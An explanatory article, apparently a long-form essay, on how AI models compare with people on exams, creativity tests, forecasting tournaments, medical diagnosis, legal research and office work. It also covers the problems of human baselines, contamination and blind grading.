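GPT-4 is more than three years old, and current models would very likely do better on both halves of the exam. But a high overall percentile could still hide weak essays. Suppose a newer model scored a perfect 200 on the multiple-choice half but only matched GPT-4's 140 on the written half. On Martínez's assumptions, its total of 340 would beat about 94% of first-time takers and about 91% of those who passed. It would rank in the top 10% of newly qualified lawyers, even though about 85% of them wrote better essays.

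No row in the table includes typical adults. Nearly everyone who takes the exam has a law degree, and an untrained adult who guessed would get about a quarter of the four-option questions right. GPT-4 was surely near the top of all adults in 2023 whichever row is used, and the dispute was about how many lawyers it could beat.

### Pass marks and hard questions

Other professions tend to publish a pass mark instead of a full distribution of scores. In 2023 Microsoft researchers reported that GPT-4 scored more than 20 points above the pass mark on practice material for the United States Medical Licensing Examination. In late 2025 most of the leading reasoning models passed mock versions of all three levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst exam for investment professionals.

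How a pass ranks a model against people depends on the exam. About 90% or more of students at American medical schools pass each part of the licensing exam on their first attempt, so a model that barely passes could be in the bottom tenth of them. Fewer than half of candidates usually pass the first level of the finance exam, so a model that barely passes does better than more than half of them. GPT-4 was well above the pass mark in medicine, but its 20-point margin can't be converted to a percentile without the distribution of students' scores.

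Few question sets have been tried on people without the right training. One that has is GPQA, a 2023 set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions, then other specialists in the same field and skilled people from other fields answered them. The second group of specialists got 65% right, while the people from other fields got 34%, although they spent more than half an hour on each question on average and could search the web.

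With four options, blind guessing scores 25%. If people guess whenever they don't know, the share they actually know is:

share known = (score − 25%) ÷ 75%

That gives about 53% for the specialists and 12% for the outsiders. The outsiders were highly educated, so the typical adult would presumably know even less. OpenAI's o1 model passed the specialists' score in 2024, and later models have scored higher. Matching the typical person is no longer an interesting bar on this kind of question, because that person would score barely above chance.

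Critics of the multiple-choice format object that a test taker can rule out implausible options without being able to produce the right answer alone, and that real questions, such as a tenant's, don't come with options. The usual reply is that people see the same options, but the ranking is fair only if the options help people and models equally. GPT-4's bar results suggest they may not, as it ranked 37 percentile points higher on multiple choice than on written work when compared with first-time takers. A better reply is to ask for written answers as well. The third level of the finance exam does this, so the models that passed it had to write some of their answers.

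### Tests taken by ordinary people

Psychological tests have a more suitable reference population, because researchers develop them on the general public. In 2025 a team led by Katja Schlegel of the University of Bern gave six chat assistants five tests of emotional intelligence. A typical item describes an upsetting situation and asks which reaction would help most. The assistants averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people.

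Those people had taken the tests earlier, in the original validation studies. Both figures are averages, so they give no percentile. More importantly, test-takers score well by recognizing the sensible reaction on paper. Plenty of people know they should let a furious colleague finish talking but interrupt anyway. An assistant never has to control a temper, so the same score may represent less ability in an assistant than in a person.

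Volunteers may also not be trying very hard, which would make the typical person look worse than they are. Someone answering a questionnaire for a small fee has less reason to concentrate than a law graduate whose career depends on the result, and an assistant doesn't get bored. Researchers can pay for correct answers, as GPQA did, or use exams on which people's careers depend. But Gwern's reading list suggests that strong incentives don't always prevent basic errors.

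#### The hundred-thousand-person creativity study

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of this kind, and it compared language models with 100,000 people. The main test was the Divergent Association Task, in which the test taker lists ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program measures how far apart their meanings are, using the patterns in which words occur together in large bodies of text, so "cat" and "parliament" would score higher as a pair than "cat" and "dog". The final score is the average distance over all pairs of the first seven valid words, multiplied by 100.

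Some models beat the average person on a creativity task, but the more creative half of the participants beat every model, and the top tenth did so by a wider margin, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Artificial intelligence can now beat average humans in creativity, study finds*. The comparison appears to be between group averages. If scores follow a normal curve, the average member of the top half is at about the 79th percentile, so a model that beats the average person but loses to the average of the top half could be anywhere from the 50th to the 79th. Jay Olson, who devised the task and co-wrote the study, said in the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most* that "a big chunk of people" can outperform the models.

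*Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) had earlier ranked models higher, finding that GPT-4 outperformed 96% of people on the same task when it always picked the most likely next word. The two studies used different settings and different people, and the same test can evidently place the same model either near the top-decile bar or well short of it.

The task may not measure creativity in models at all. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, compared models with a program that has no creative ability and draws nouns at random from a dictionary. When they used a newer method of measuring distance between words, no family of models beat the program at any setting they tried. Most families also scored higher when told to maximize their score on the task instead of being given the normal instructions.

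The researchers then required the ten words to relate to a cue word as well as differ from each other. Smaller models often scored as the most creative, while more advanced ones kept closer to the cue and produced less varied lists. The researchers suspect that training models to be helpful makes their output more appropriate and less novel.

The task is a useful measure of creative thinking in people because those who do well on it also tend to do well on other tests of creative thinking. The same link may not hold for a model. A person who does well on the multiple-choice half of the bar exam can probably write a competent essay, since both depend on the same three years of study, but GPT-4 did better on the multiple-choice half than on the essays. Ranking a model on a human scale assumes that the scale measures the same thing in models and people.

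Leading models matched the human average on another word-association test in *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025), but the top person scored 0.8501 against 0.8251 for the top model. Larger models may not close such gaps quickly. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* tested 35 models, from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and found that gains in creativity shrank as models grew.

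### Questions nobody can have memorized

Models train on text from much of the internet, so they may have seen a test's questions and answers before taking it, a problem researchers call contamination. OpenAI said it searched GPT-4's training data for exam questions, scored the model with and without the questions it found, and reported the lower score. Such checks catch copies more easily than paraphrases. Martínez similarly argues that people take the bar exam closed-book, while a model that has absorbed much of the published legal text is in effect taking it open-book.

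That hardly matters to the tenant, but it does to anyone who takes a score as evidence of reasoning about new problems.

Forecasting avoids the problem, because the answers don't exist yet, as Metaculus (2026) points out. Forecasters give probabilities for events such as an interest-rate cut, and researchers score them once the result is known. One common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

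The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

#### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with the public and superforecasters, and lower scores are better. In 2024 the public scored 0.121 and superforecasters 0.096, according to *Foresight Arena* (2026). The best models at that time scored 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast, about level with the public, and 0.136 when they couldn't.

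The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. Failing to find a difference is weaker than showing that there is none. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets.

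The human baseline is the weak point, as the institute acknowledges. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied that its superforecasters normally work in teams and keep updating their forecasts, but in 2024 they worked largely alone and updated little. The company also doubts that the systems are forecasting independently, because one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its point about teams is sound. However, the superforecasters' benchmark is the median of many forecasts, which is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast.

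The copying objection applies to people as well as to AI. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August and found that none demonstrably beat the market price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Parity on market questions may therefore mean little more than that both ended up near the price.

#### Live tournaments

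Some contests have people and machines forecast the same events at the same time, so they don't need a human baseline from 2024. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, working alone in Texas, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters and that the cup covers only about four months. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written while the cup was still running, a human forecaster who works with one of the AI companies called such placings "more like exhibition results" than a strict contest.

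In a stricter comparison, Metaculus selects ten Pro Forecasters to answer the same questions as the ten best bots, and neither side can see the other's forecasts. Metaculus combines each team's predictions and scores the two against each other. A negative score means the bots lost.

| Season | Bots' average score per question against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
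| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports for Metaculus that the summer gap is well within chance (p = 0.935). In spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but average scores were nearly tied because the bots' wins were often by larger margins.

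The choice of human standard matters here too. As a team, the best bots now match professional forecasters, who are much better than the typical person. In a study that Hindustan Times describes, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead about as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. The bots still fall short of the best humans, since professionals took the top four individual places in the summer and six of the top ten. A year earlier, the bots were clearly behind. With so few questions and so many entrants, though, luck had a good deal to do with the exact order.

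#### Forecasting bots and chat assistants

Unlike an ordinary chat assistant, most of the top forecasting bots combine several language models with news searches and further steps for checking and averaging their forecasts. Metaculus also enters ordinary models with a standard prompt and a news feed, and in the spring only one of them, based on GPT-5.1, made the top 20 of 173 bots. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, puts general models like ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialized systems. If that is right, an ordinary assistant may soon match top human forecasters on standard questions.

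People who ask for advice usually need a different kind of forecast, an answer to what forecasters call a conditional question. The tenant wants to know how likely she is to keep her home if she contests the notice, and how likely if she negotiates. The café owner wants to know what a second shop would do to his profits. About a year before that article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Astral Codex Ten consulted thought that AI still trailed the top superforecasters on them, and wouldn't guess whether it was better or worse than the average smart person.

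## Answers and documents graded blind against professionals' work

Researchers can't grade a reply to a landlord or a plan for a second café with an answer key, because several answers would be acceptable and some would be better than others. To compare assistants with people on such work, they give a professional and a model the same brief, then ask experts to grade both results without knowing who wrote which.

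Some graders compare two pieces of work and pick the better one, which gives a win rate. Others score each piece against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain and mistakes it should avoid. A rubric for the tenant's question might award a mark for telling her to check the date on the notice. Experts write the rubric, but an AI can do the scoring, so researchers can grade thousands of answers cheaply.

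These comparisons grade assistants against people who do the work for a living, a far harder standard than the typical adult. In the invented housing example, an answer that beat 93% of all adults beat only 14% of housing lawyers. An assistant that matches lawyers or doctors almost certainly does better than most untrained adults at the same task, though the studies rarely include untrained adults to confirm it. An assistant that does worse than the professionals may also do better than most untrained adults.

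### Diagnosis

In early comparisons, models diagnosed patients about as accurately as non-expert physicians and less accurately than experts. Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison*, pooled 83 studies published between June 2018 and June 2024. On average, the models gave the right diagnosis 52.1% of the time. Seventeen of the studies also tested physicians. Non-expert physicians were 0.6 percentage points more accurate than the models, and experts were 15.8 points more accurate.

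The near-tie with non-experts is uncertain. Its margin of error runs from a lead of 14.5 points for the models to a lead of 15.7 for the doctors, so the data would fit a clear win for either side. Takita and colleagues rated 76% of the studies as being at high risk of bias, mostly because they used few cases or because nobody knew whether the models had seen the cases in training. Most of the studies tested GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which are now very old. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* adds that few of the studies reported their prompts in a standard way, so we can't tell from the pooled figure whether wrong answers came from weak models or badly worded questions.

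#### The emergency room study

*Superhuman performance of a large language model* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) reports a stronger test of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers). Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston asked o1 and two attending physicians, who are fully trained doctors, to list possible diagnoses for 79 randomly selected emergency patients at three points in each patient's visit. Two other attending physicians graded the lists blind. The table gives the share of cases in which a list included the exact diagnosis or something very close.

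| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| First examination by a doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

At triage, when doctors know least about the patient, o1 was right in 52 cases and the better physician was right in 43. By admission, the gap had shrunk to three cases. Hoodline (2026) reports that *Science* published the study in April 2026 with 76 cases instead of 79.

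Brodeur and colleagues also checked the blinding by asking the graders to guess whether a person or an AI had written each list. One grader answered "can't tell" 83.5% of the time and guessed correctly 14.8% of the time. If both figures are shares of all the lists, about nine in ten of that grader's guesses were right, so the source of a few lists was recognizable. The other grader answered "can't tell" about as often and was usually wrong when guessing.

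Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, had expected the experiment to be fun but not to work that well, according to Fortune (2026). Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* reports that he has since described the results as definitive evidence that reasoning models can diagnose at the highest levels of human performance. The emergency room data are too limited to support that claim, because they compare the model with only two doctors. If all three were drawn at random from the same profession, a model no better than the typical attending physician would still come first about a third of the time. Brodeur and colleagues also point out that emergency doctors mostly decide who needs immediate treatment and where to send each patient, and that an exact diagnosis often comes later.

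#### Cases from earlier studies

The same paper also uses results from larger groups of doctors in earlier experiments. In one, doctors read five written cases and explained what they would do next for each patient. Their median score was 34% when they could use search engines and medical reference works, and the middle half of their answers scored between 23% and 48%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early release of o1, had a median score of 86%. If the doctors' scores follow a normal curve, the top tenth starts at about 58%, well below o1-preview's median.

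That comparison wasn't blind, because the graders marked only the model's answers and took the doctors' marks from the earlier study. It also covered only five cases. But these weaknesses are unlikely to explain a lead of about 50 points, and doctors who had used GPT-4 scored only 41%, about the same as GPT-4 alone.

Elsewhere the AI's lead depends on what the graders measured. On 20 teaching cases, o1-preview earned a perfect mark for explaining its reasoning in 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians. But there was no significant difference in how many of the diagnoses too dangerous to miss each had listed. On another six cases, o1-preview scored 20 points above doctors using ordinary resources, but the margin of error just included zero. The preprint's abstract still claims superhuman ability in every experiment.

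#### Hard cases, one question at a time

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a Microsoft study, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) made doctors and models ask for the relevant facts, all of which a written case would include. For each of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, they revealed only two or three sentences about the patient at the start. The doctor or model could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file acted as gatekeeper and released facts only on request. If the original doctors had never run a requested test, the gatekeeper made up a plausible result, because "not available" would have hinted that the test was irrelevant.

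Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one model play five doctors who debate the case. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests, and one checks the others' work. The researchers counted the cost of every test.

| | Correct diagnosis | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
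| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The best physician reached 41%, so even GPT-4o, a 2024 model that doesn't reason at length, beat every doctor. But the doctors were at a disadvantage. All 21 were generalists, who in practice would send many of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines, reference works and AI because the answers were online, so they worked from memory. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. Nori and colleagues ask whether a whole hospital team would be a better comparison.

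An AI judge, o3, decided which diagnoses were correct, and this could have favoured the systems built on o3. Doctors regraded 112 of its decisions and disagreed with only five, four of which had wrongly marked a diagnosis as incorrect. A more serious problem is that every patient in the set was seriously or unusually ill. A system that always suspected something rare would do well on these cases and badly in a general practice, and the study could not detect this weakness because it included no healthy patients.

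Doctors score 20% or 92% depending on which patients the researchers pick, and a model's lead over them can shrink from 59 points to 7. In *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians*, which used emergency cases sorted into common diagnostic groups, the doctors were right 92% of the time and GPT-4o 99%. The researchers saw no clear evidence that the models were better.

### Medical advice and the harm it could do

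Patients usually ask an assistant for advice, not just a diagnosis. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, tests replies to 5,000 health conversations, which an AI judge grades using criteria that 262 physicians wrote. Physicians who wrote their own replies unaided scored below the best models of the time. Others, who started from the models' replies, were able to improve those from models of September 2024 but not those from models of April 2025. In 2026, Soskin Hicks and colleagues followed this with HealthBench Professional, which draws on real chats with clinicians.

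An overall score doesn't show how bad the mistakes were. The parent asking about a feverish toddler would accept a clumsy reply, but not one that left out the signs of meningitis. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that measures potential harm directly. It uses 100 Stanford cases in which a family doctor wrote to a specialist for advice, lightly altered to protect patients, and 1,000 variants. Eight language models suggested good and bad actions that someone might recommend in each case. A physician merged similar suggestions with AI help, and physicians checked the 4,249 that remained. Three physicians then rated each action from 1 to 9. Recommending an action rated 3 or lower counts as harm, and so does omitting one rated 7 or higher. Harm counts as severe only if all three raters gave the extreme score.

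In the latest version of the paper, which covers models up to mid-2026, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% for the best system to 24.6% for the worst. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Tools that search medical sources before answering did better than general chat models. Every system had less potential for harm than doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Doing nothing looks especially bad here because a doctor had already thought each patient's problem worth a specialist's opinion.

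These rates don't translate directly into injuries. The AI judge was strict and often counted an action as omitted when the reply implied it without stating it. The rates also come without a matching figure for doctors. Wu and colleagues instead compared people and models on a single overall score. In their study, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases. They could use search engines and reference works but no AI for some cases, GPT-5.4 for others, and anything they liked for the rest.

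Doctors with access to AI scored higher than those without it but lower than the leading models alone, partly because they left many of the AI's good suggestions out of their plans. Adding all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to the doctors' plans would have produced higher scores than either the plans or the recommendations alone. The doctors had therefore included some useful points missing from GPT-5.4's advice, though fewer than that advice would have added to their plans. Doctors who used the AI sent it fewer than two messages per case on average, but longer conversations weren't associated with higher scores.

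The NOHARM cases are letters between doctors. For patients' questions, *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a physician-led evaluation that found 5% to 13% of chatbot replies unsafe, depending on the chatbot.

### Legal research and drafting

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, has run the best-known comparisons of AI with lawyers. Its first report, from February 2025, covered seven tasks. Cognia Law, a legal services company, supplied independent lawyers as the control group, and Vals AI's software scored the answers blind, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*.

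The best AI tool equalled or beat the lawyers at extracting information from documents, answering questions about them, summarizing them, analysing transcripts and drawing up chronologies. The lawyers were better at redlining (marking up changes to a contract) and at research in EDGAR, the American database of company filings. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that the lawyers scored 70.1% on the EDGAR task and the only AI tool to enter scored 55.2%. That task takes several steps, each of which depends on the results of the last. AI was weakest at this kind of work in early 2025, and newer models are much better at it.

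A second report, from October 2025, tested work closer to legal advice. It put 200 questions about American law, of the kind that arise in private practice, to ChatGPT and three specialist legal products (Vals AI, *Industry Reports*). A US law firm supplied lawyers to represent the average lawyer working without generative AI (Artificial Lawyer, *Vals Legal AI Research Eval*, 2025). The rubric covered accuracy, supporting citations and clarity.

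LawSites (2025) reports that all four products beat the lawyers and scored within four points of one another. On the 200 questions, the lawyers' accuracy was 71%, compared with 80% for one of the specialist products, according to a press release from its maker, Alexi. *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* notes that the products struggled when a question involved the law of several states.

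An average lawyer with research tools scores 71%, and so gets about three questions in ten wrong. The reports don't give the spread of individual lawyers' scores, so we can't tell whether a tool that scored 80% would beat a large majority of lawyers or only slightly more than half. The largest legal research companies did not take part in the second report, and at least one company took part and then kept its results private. Companies that expect bad results have a reason to stay away, so the published scores may make legal AI products as a whole look better than they are. The scores are less informative about ChatGPT, which the tenant is more likely to use.

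As with the exams, the question writers had already picked out the facts that matter, whereas the tenant would have to do that herself.

### Office work

The broadest comparison is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and property managers. Within each of the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy, it selected the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages.

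The experts who wrote the tasks had at least four years' experience and an average of 14. Each turned real work into a brief with supporting files, and supplied a finished product such as a spreadsheet, legal memo or slide deck. The tasks would take an expert seven hours on average, and a few would take weeks. On 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the human and AI versions blind, spending more than an hour on each comparison.

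| Model | Released | Work that graders rated as good as or better than the expert's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 13.7% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% |

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* gives the GPT-4o figure, and CoinGeek gives the one for GPT-5. OpenAI announced the last two figures when it launched those models, so they are its scores for its own products. OpenAI has since moved to an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Without a published rate against human experts, this gain shows only that the models are still improving.

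The human experts in GDPval had an advantage because the person who wrote each brief also did the human version, and so already knew the job. But the complete briefs helped the AI. Patwardhan and colleagues note that in real life people often have to work out what the task is, and that their models did worse when the briefs contained less context. The tasks also exclude work that requires talking to people, personally identifying information, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. For the café owner, a model might produce a better spreadsheet for the second shop than an accountant does, provided that someone has already collected the right figures.

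Harder tests produce much lower numbers. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tests models on demanding work in fields such as chip design, quantitative trading and law, and the best model scores 12%. Because that is a score on the tasks rather than a win rate against people, the two tests don't contradict each other.

#### Ideas

In 2023 Karan Girotra, Lennart Meincke, Christian Terwiesch and Karl Ulrich compared product ideas from GPT-4 with ideas from students at an elite business school. The products had to be for college students and cost less than $50. The researchers used 200 student ideas from before ChatGPT existed and 200 from GPT-4, which wrote half of its ideas after seeing examples of good ones. Potential customers rated how likely they would be to buy each product. The average was 40% for the students' ideas, 47% for GPT-4's ideas without examples and 49% for its ideas with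 examples.

A few excellent ideas are worth more than a good average, so the researchers also looked at the 40 best-rated of the 400 ideas. GPT-4 had produced 35 of them. If the two sources had been equally good, GPT-4 would have produced about 20.

The students were trained in product design but weren't professionals, so this is a lower bar than GDPval's. The customers also rated short descriptions, and people often say they would buy things and then don't. A café owner who asks an assistant for ten new menu items will probably get better ones than most of his friends would suggest, but blind ratings of a paragraph can't show whether any of them would make money.

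### How high in the profession

The studies use different professionals under different conditions, which changes what a win is worth.

| Comparison | Professionals | Their tools and time | Where the AI came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues, emergency cases (o1) | 2 attending physicians | The same patient information as the model | Above both |
| Brodeur and colleagues, next steps in treatment (o1-preview) | Physicians from an earlier study, 199 answers | Search engines and reference works | Inside the top tenth |
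| Nori and colleagues (GPT-4o, o3) | 21 generalists | No outside help; 11.8 minutes per case | Above the best |
| Wu and colleagues (leading models of 2026) | 101 generalists | With and without AI | Above the average, even with AI |
| Vals AI, legal research (ChatGPT and three others) | The average lawyer | No generative AI | Above the average |
| Patwardhan and colleagues (Claude Opus 4.1) | Experts with 14 years' experience | About 7 hours per task | Slightly below the median |
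| GDPval, later result (GPT-5.4) | The same | The same | Above the median, perhaps in the top tenth |

The last row is uncertain because 83% is a win rate. By the conversion used earlier, it would put GPT-5.4 at about the 83rd percentile of these experts if nobody's work varied from one attempt to the next, and about the 95th if it varied as much as the experts differ from one another. The 83% counts ties as wins, which makes both figures somewhat too high, while grading errors lower them.

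No study here identifies the best human at each task. Nori and colleagues come closest by reporting their top physician's results, but the best of 21 tired generalists is far from the best diagnostician in the world, or from the specialists who originally solved the cases.

Since about 2025, leading models have matched or beaten the average professional on most written tasks graded blind against professionals' work. They would easily beat the typical untrained adult, who would do worse than the professionals on almost all of these tasks.

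### What the graders can miss

Appearance influences graders, even experts who are trying to judge substance. In GDPval's first round, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win rate and stood out for its layouts and slides, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy and lost mainly on formatting. GPT-5's win rate rose by five points when Patwardhan and colleagues prompted it to check its documents carefully, including their layout. They had removed the models' names from the files, but graders could still have recognized which model wrote a file, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

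Length can have a similar effect. A rubric that awards a mark for each useful point favours longer answers, and a busy doctor writes less than a chatbot. Wu and colleagues tested for this by penalizing answers longer than the longest expert answer. The models' ranking barely changed, so length doesn't explain why one model beats another. It could still explain part of the gap between models and doctors, because the penalty affects only very long answers and doesn't make up for the marks that short ones miss.

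Experts also disagree with each other. On GDPval, two graders picked the same winner 71% of the time. Suppose that each grader independently identifies the better piece of work with probability p, and that there are no ties. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71, which gives p ≈ 0.82

With graders like that, a model that did better work on every task would win only 82% of the comparisons, and GPT-5.4 already wins 83%. The ceiling is probably higher, because graders make fewer mistakes when one piece of work is much better than the other. But a win rate in the 80s leaves little room to show further progress, which may be one reason OpenAI made a harder second version.

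AI judges can also be unreliable. OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with human experts on 66% of GDPval comparisons, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a Gemini model agreed with experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%), but with so few comparisons the true rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower. AI judges do much worse when researchers ask them for an overall mark. *No-Harm-Jury* cites an experiment in which several models' marks had an agreement score of 0.042, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge in NOHARM only has to decide whether a reply contains a particular action, and it agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with each other (0.80 against 0.78 on a similar scale).

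Invented facts are hard to spot because they look like real ones. A grader comparing two legal memos would have to look up every case to notice that one doesn't exist. Some rubrics now address this, such as Vals AI's, whose criteria include whether citations support the answer. In the legal test that IBTimes UK describes, a model gets no credit on the main measure for work that cites a nonexistent case or gets an important fact wrong. A head-to-head comparison has no such rule, so a well-written memo with one invented case can still win if the grader doesn't check.

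Averages can also hide rare but dangerous mistakes. Suppose an assistant and a nurse each answer 100 parents' questions about fevers. The assistant's reply is clearer in 97 cases, but in the other three it tells parents whose child has meningitis to wait until morning. Most people would still choose the nurse, even though the assistant wins 97% of the comparisons.

NOHARM counts a severe error 24 times as heavily as a mild one, and a moderate error eight times as heavily. In a hypothetical case, a good reply should include one action whose omission could cause severe harm, three whose omission could cause moderate harm and ten whose omission could cause mild harm. The weights add up to 24 + 24 + 10 = 58.

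| Reply | Share of actions included | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Omits only the severe action | 13 of 14 (93%) | 34 of 58 (59%) |
| Omits all ten mild actions | 4 of 14 (29%) | 48 of 58 (83%) |

A simple count ranks the more dangerous reply well ahead, but the weighted score reverses the order. The weights are a judgement. Wu and colleagues chose them because the ranking of models was stable around those values. This stability shows that the ranking doesn't depend on the exact weights, but it doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

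The person asking will find omissions particularly hard to detect. Wu and colleagues warn that an incomplete answer from a trusted source looks just like a complete one. If an assistant gives the parent sensible advice on fluids and paracetamol but never mentions pressing on the rash to see whether it fades, every sentence is correct, and the parent can't know what is missing.

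## Trials in which people talk with the assistant

A reply can also be incomplete because the person asking left something out. The parent might type only that the child has a fever, and mention the rash later or never. Blind grading misses this because the assistant gets a complete brief and nobody has to act on its reply. To find out how much an assistant helps, researchers have to let people talk to it and see what they decide.

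The usual method is a randomized trial. Suppose 300 tenants get the same letter from a landlord. Researchers randomly assign 100 of them to an assistant, 100 to a housing lawyer, and 100 to whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine or a relative. Each tenant writes down what she would do, and experts grade the decisions without knowing which help each tenant had. Because the groups were formed at random, any large difference in their grades probably comes from the help.

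Researchers can also paste the letter into the assistant themselves and mark its answer, a condition called AI alone. In the condition called person with AI, a tenant talks to the assistant and then decides for herself. The score for AI alone shows what the assistant can do when given all the facts. The score for the person with AI shows how much of that ability reaches the tenant, and the assistant has helped her only if this score is higher than that of tenants who had no assistant.

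### AMIE, with actors and with patients

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), the Google model that Mollick cited early on, is a language model system for medical conversations. In the trial, actors playing patients didn't know whether they were typing to AMIE or to a doctor, and specialists graded the consultations.

That set-up helped AMIE in two ways. The actors have learned their cases and answer whatever the doctor asks, and few primary care doctors are used to consulting by typing. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) gives some idea of how much the typing mattered. In its pilot, AMIE and primary care physicians each saw patient-actors by text, voice and video, and software scored the consultations.

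| Score for | AMIE: text | AMIE: voice | AMIE: video | Physicians: text | Physicians: voice | Physicians: video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 78.3% | 78.3% | 81.7% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 72.5% |
| Observing and examining | 42.5% | 52.1% | 70.4% | 26.2% | 37.9% | 55.0% |
| Reasoning and diagnosis | 92.5% | 90.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 76.2% |

The physicians' history-taking scores improved by 20 points when they could speak, while AMIE's didn't change, so AMIE's lead shrank from 21 points over text to less than one over the phone. AMIE kept its lead in diagnosis in every medium. The pilot was small, with margins of error of ten points or more on many of the scores, but it suggests that text-only comparisons exaggerate how much better AMIE is at interviewing patients.

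AMIE has since been tested with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with it before an urgent appointment at a Boston primary care clinic between April and November 2025. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. A physician watched every chat through a shared screen and could stop it. The clinician who saw the patient received the transcript. Eight weeks later, three internists used the patient's records to establish the final diagnosis.

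AMIE listed the final diagnosis among its first seven suggestions for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and listed it first for 55. Other physicians, who didn't know the source, rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as the clinicians' on quality, appropriateness and safety. But they rated the clinicians' plans as significantly more practical and better value for money.

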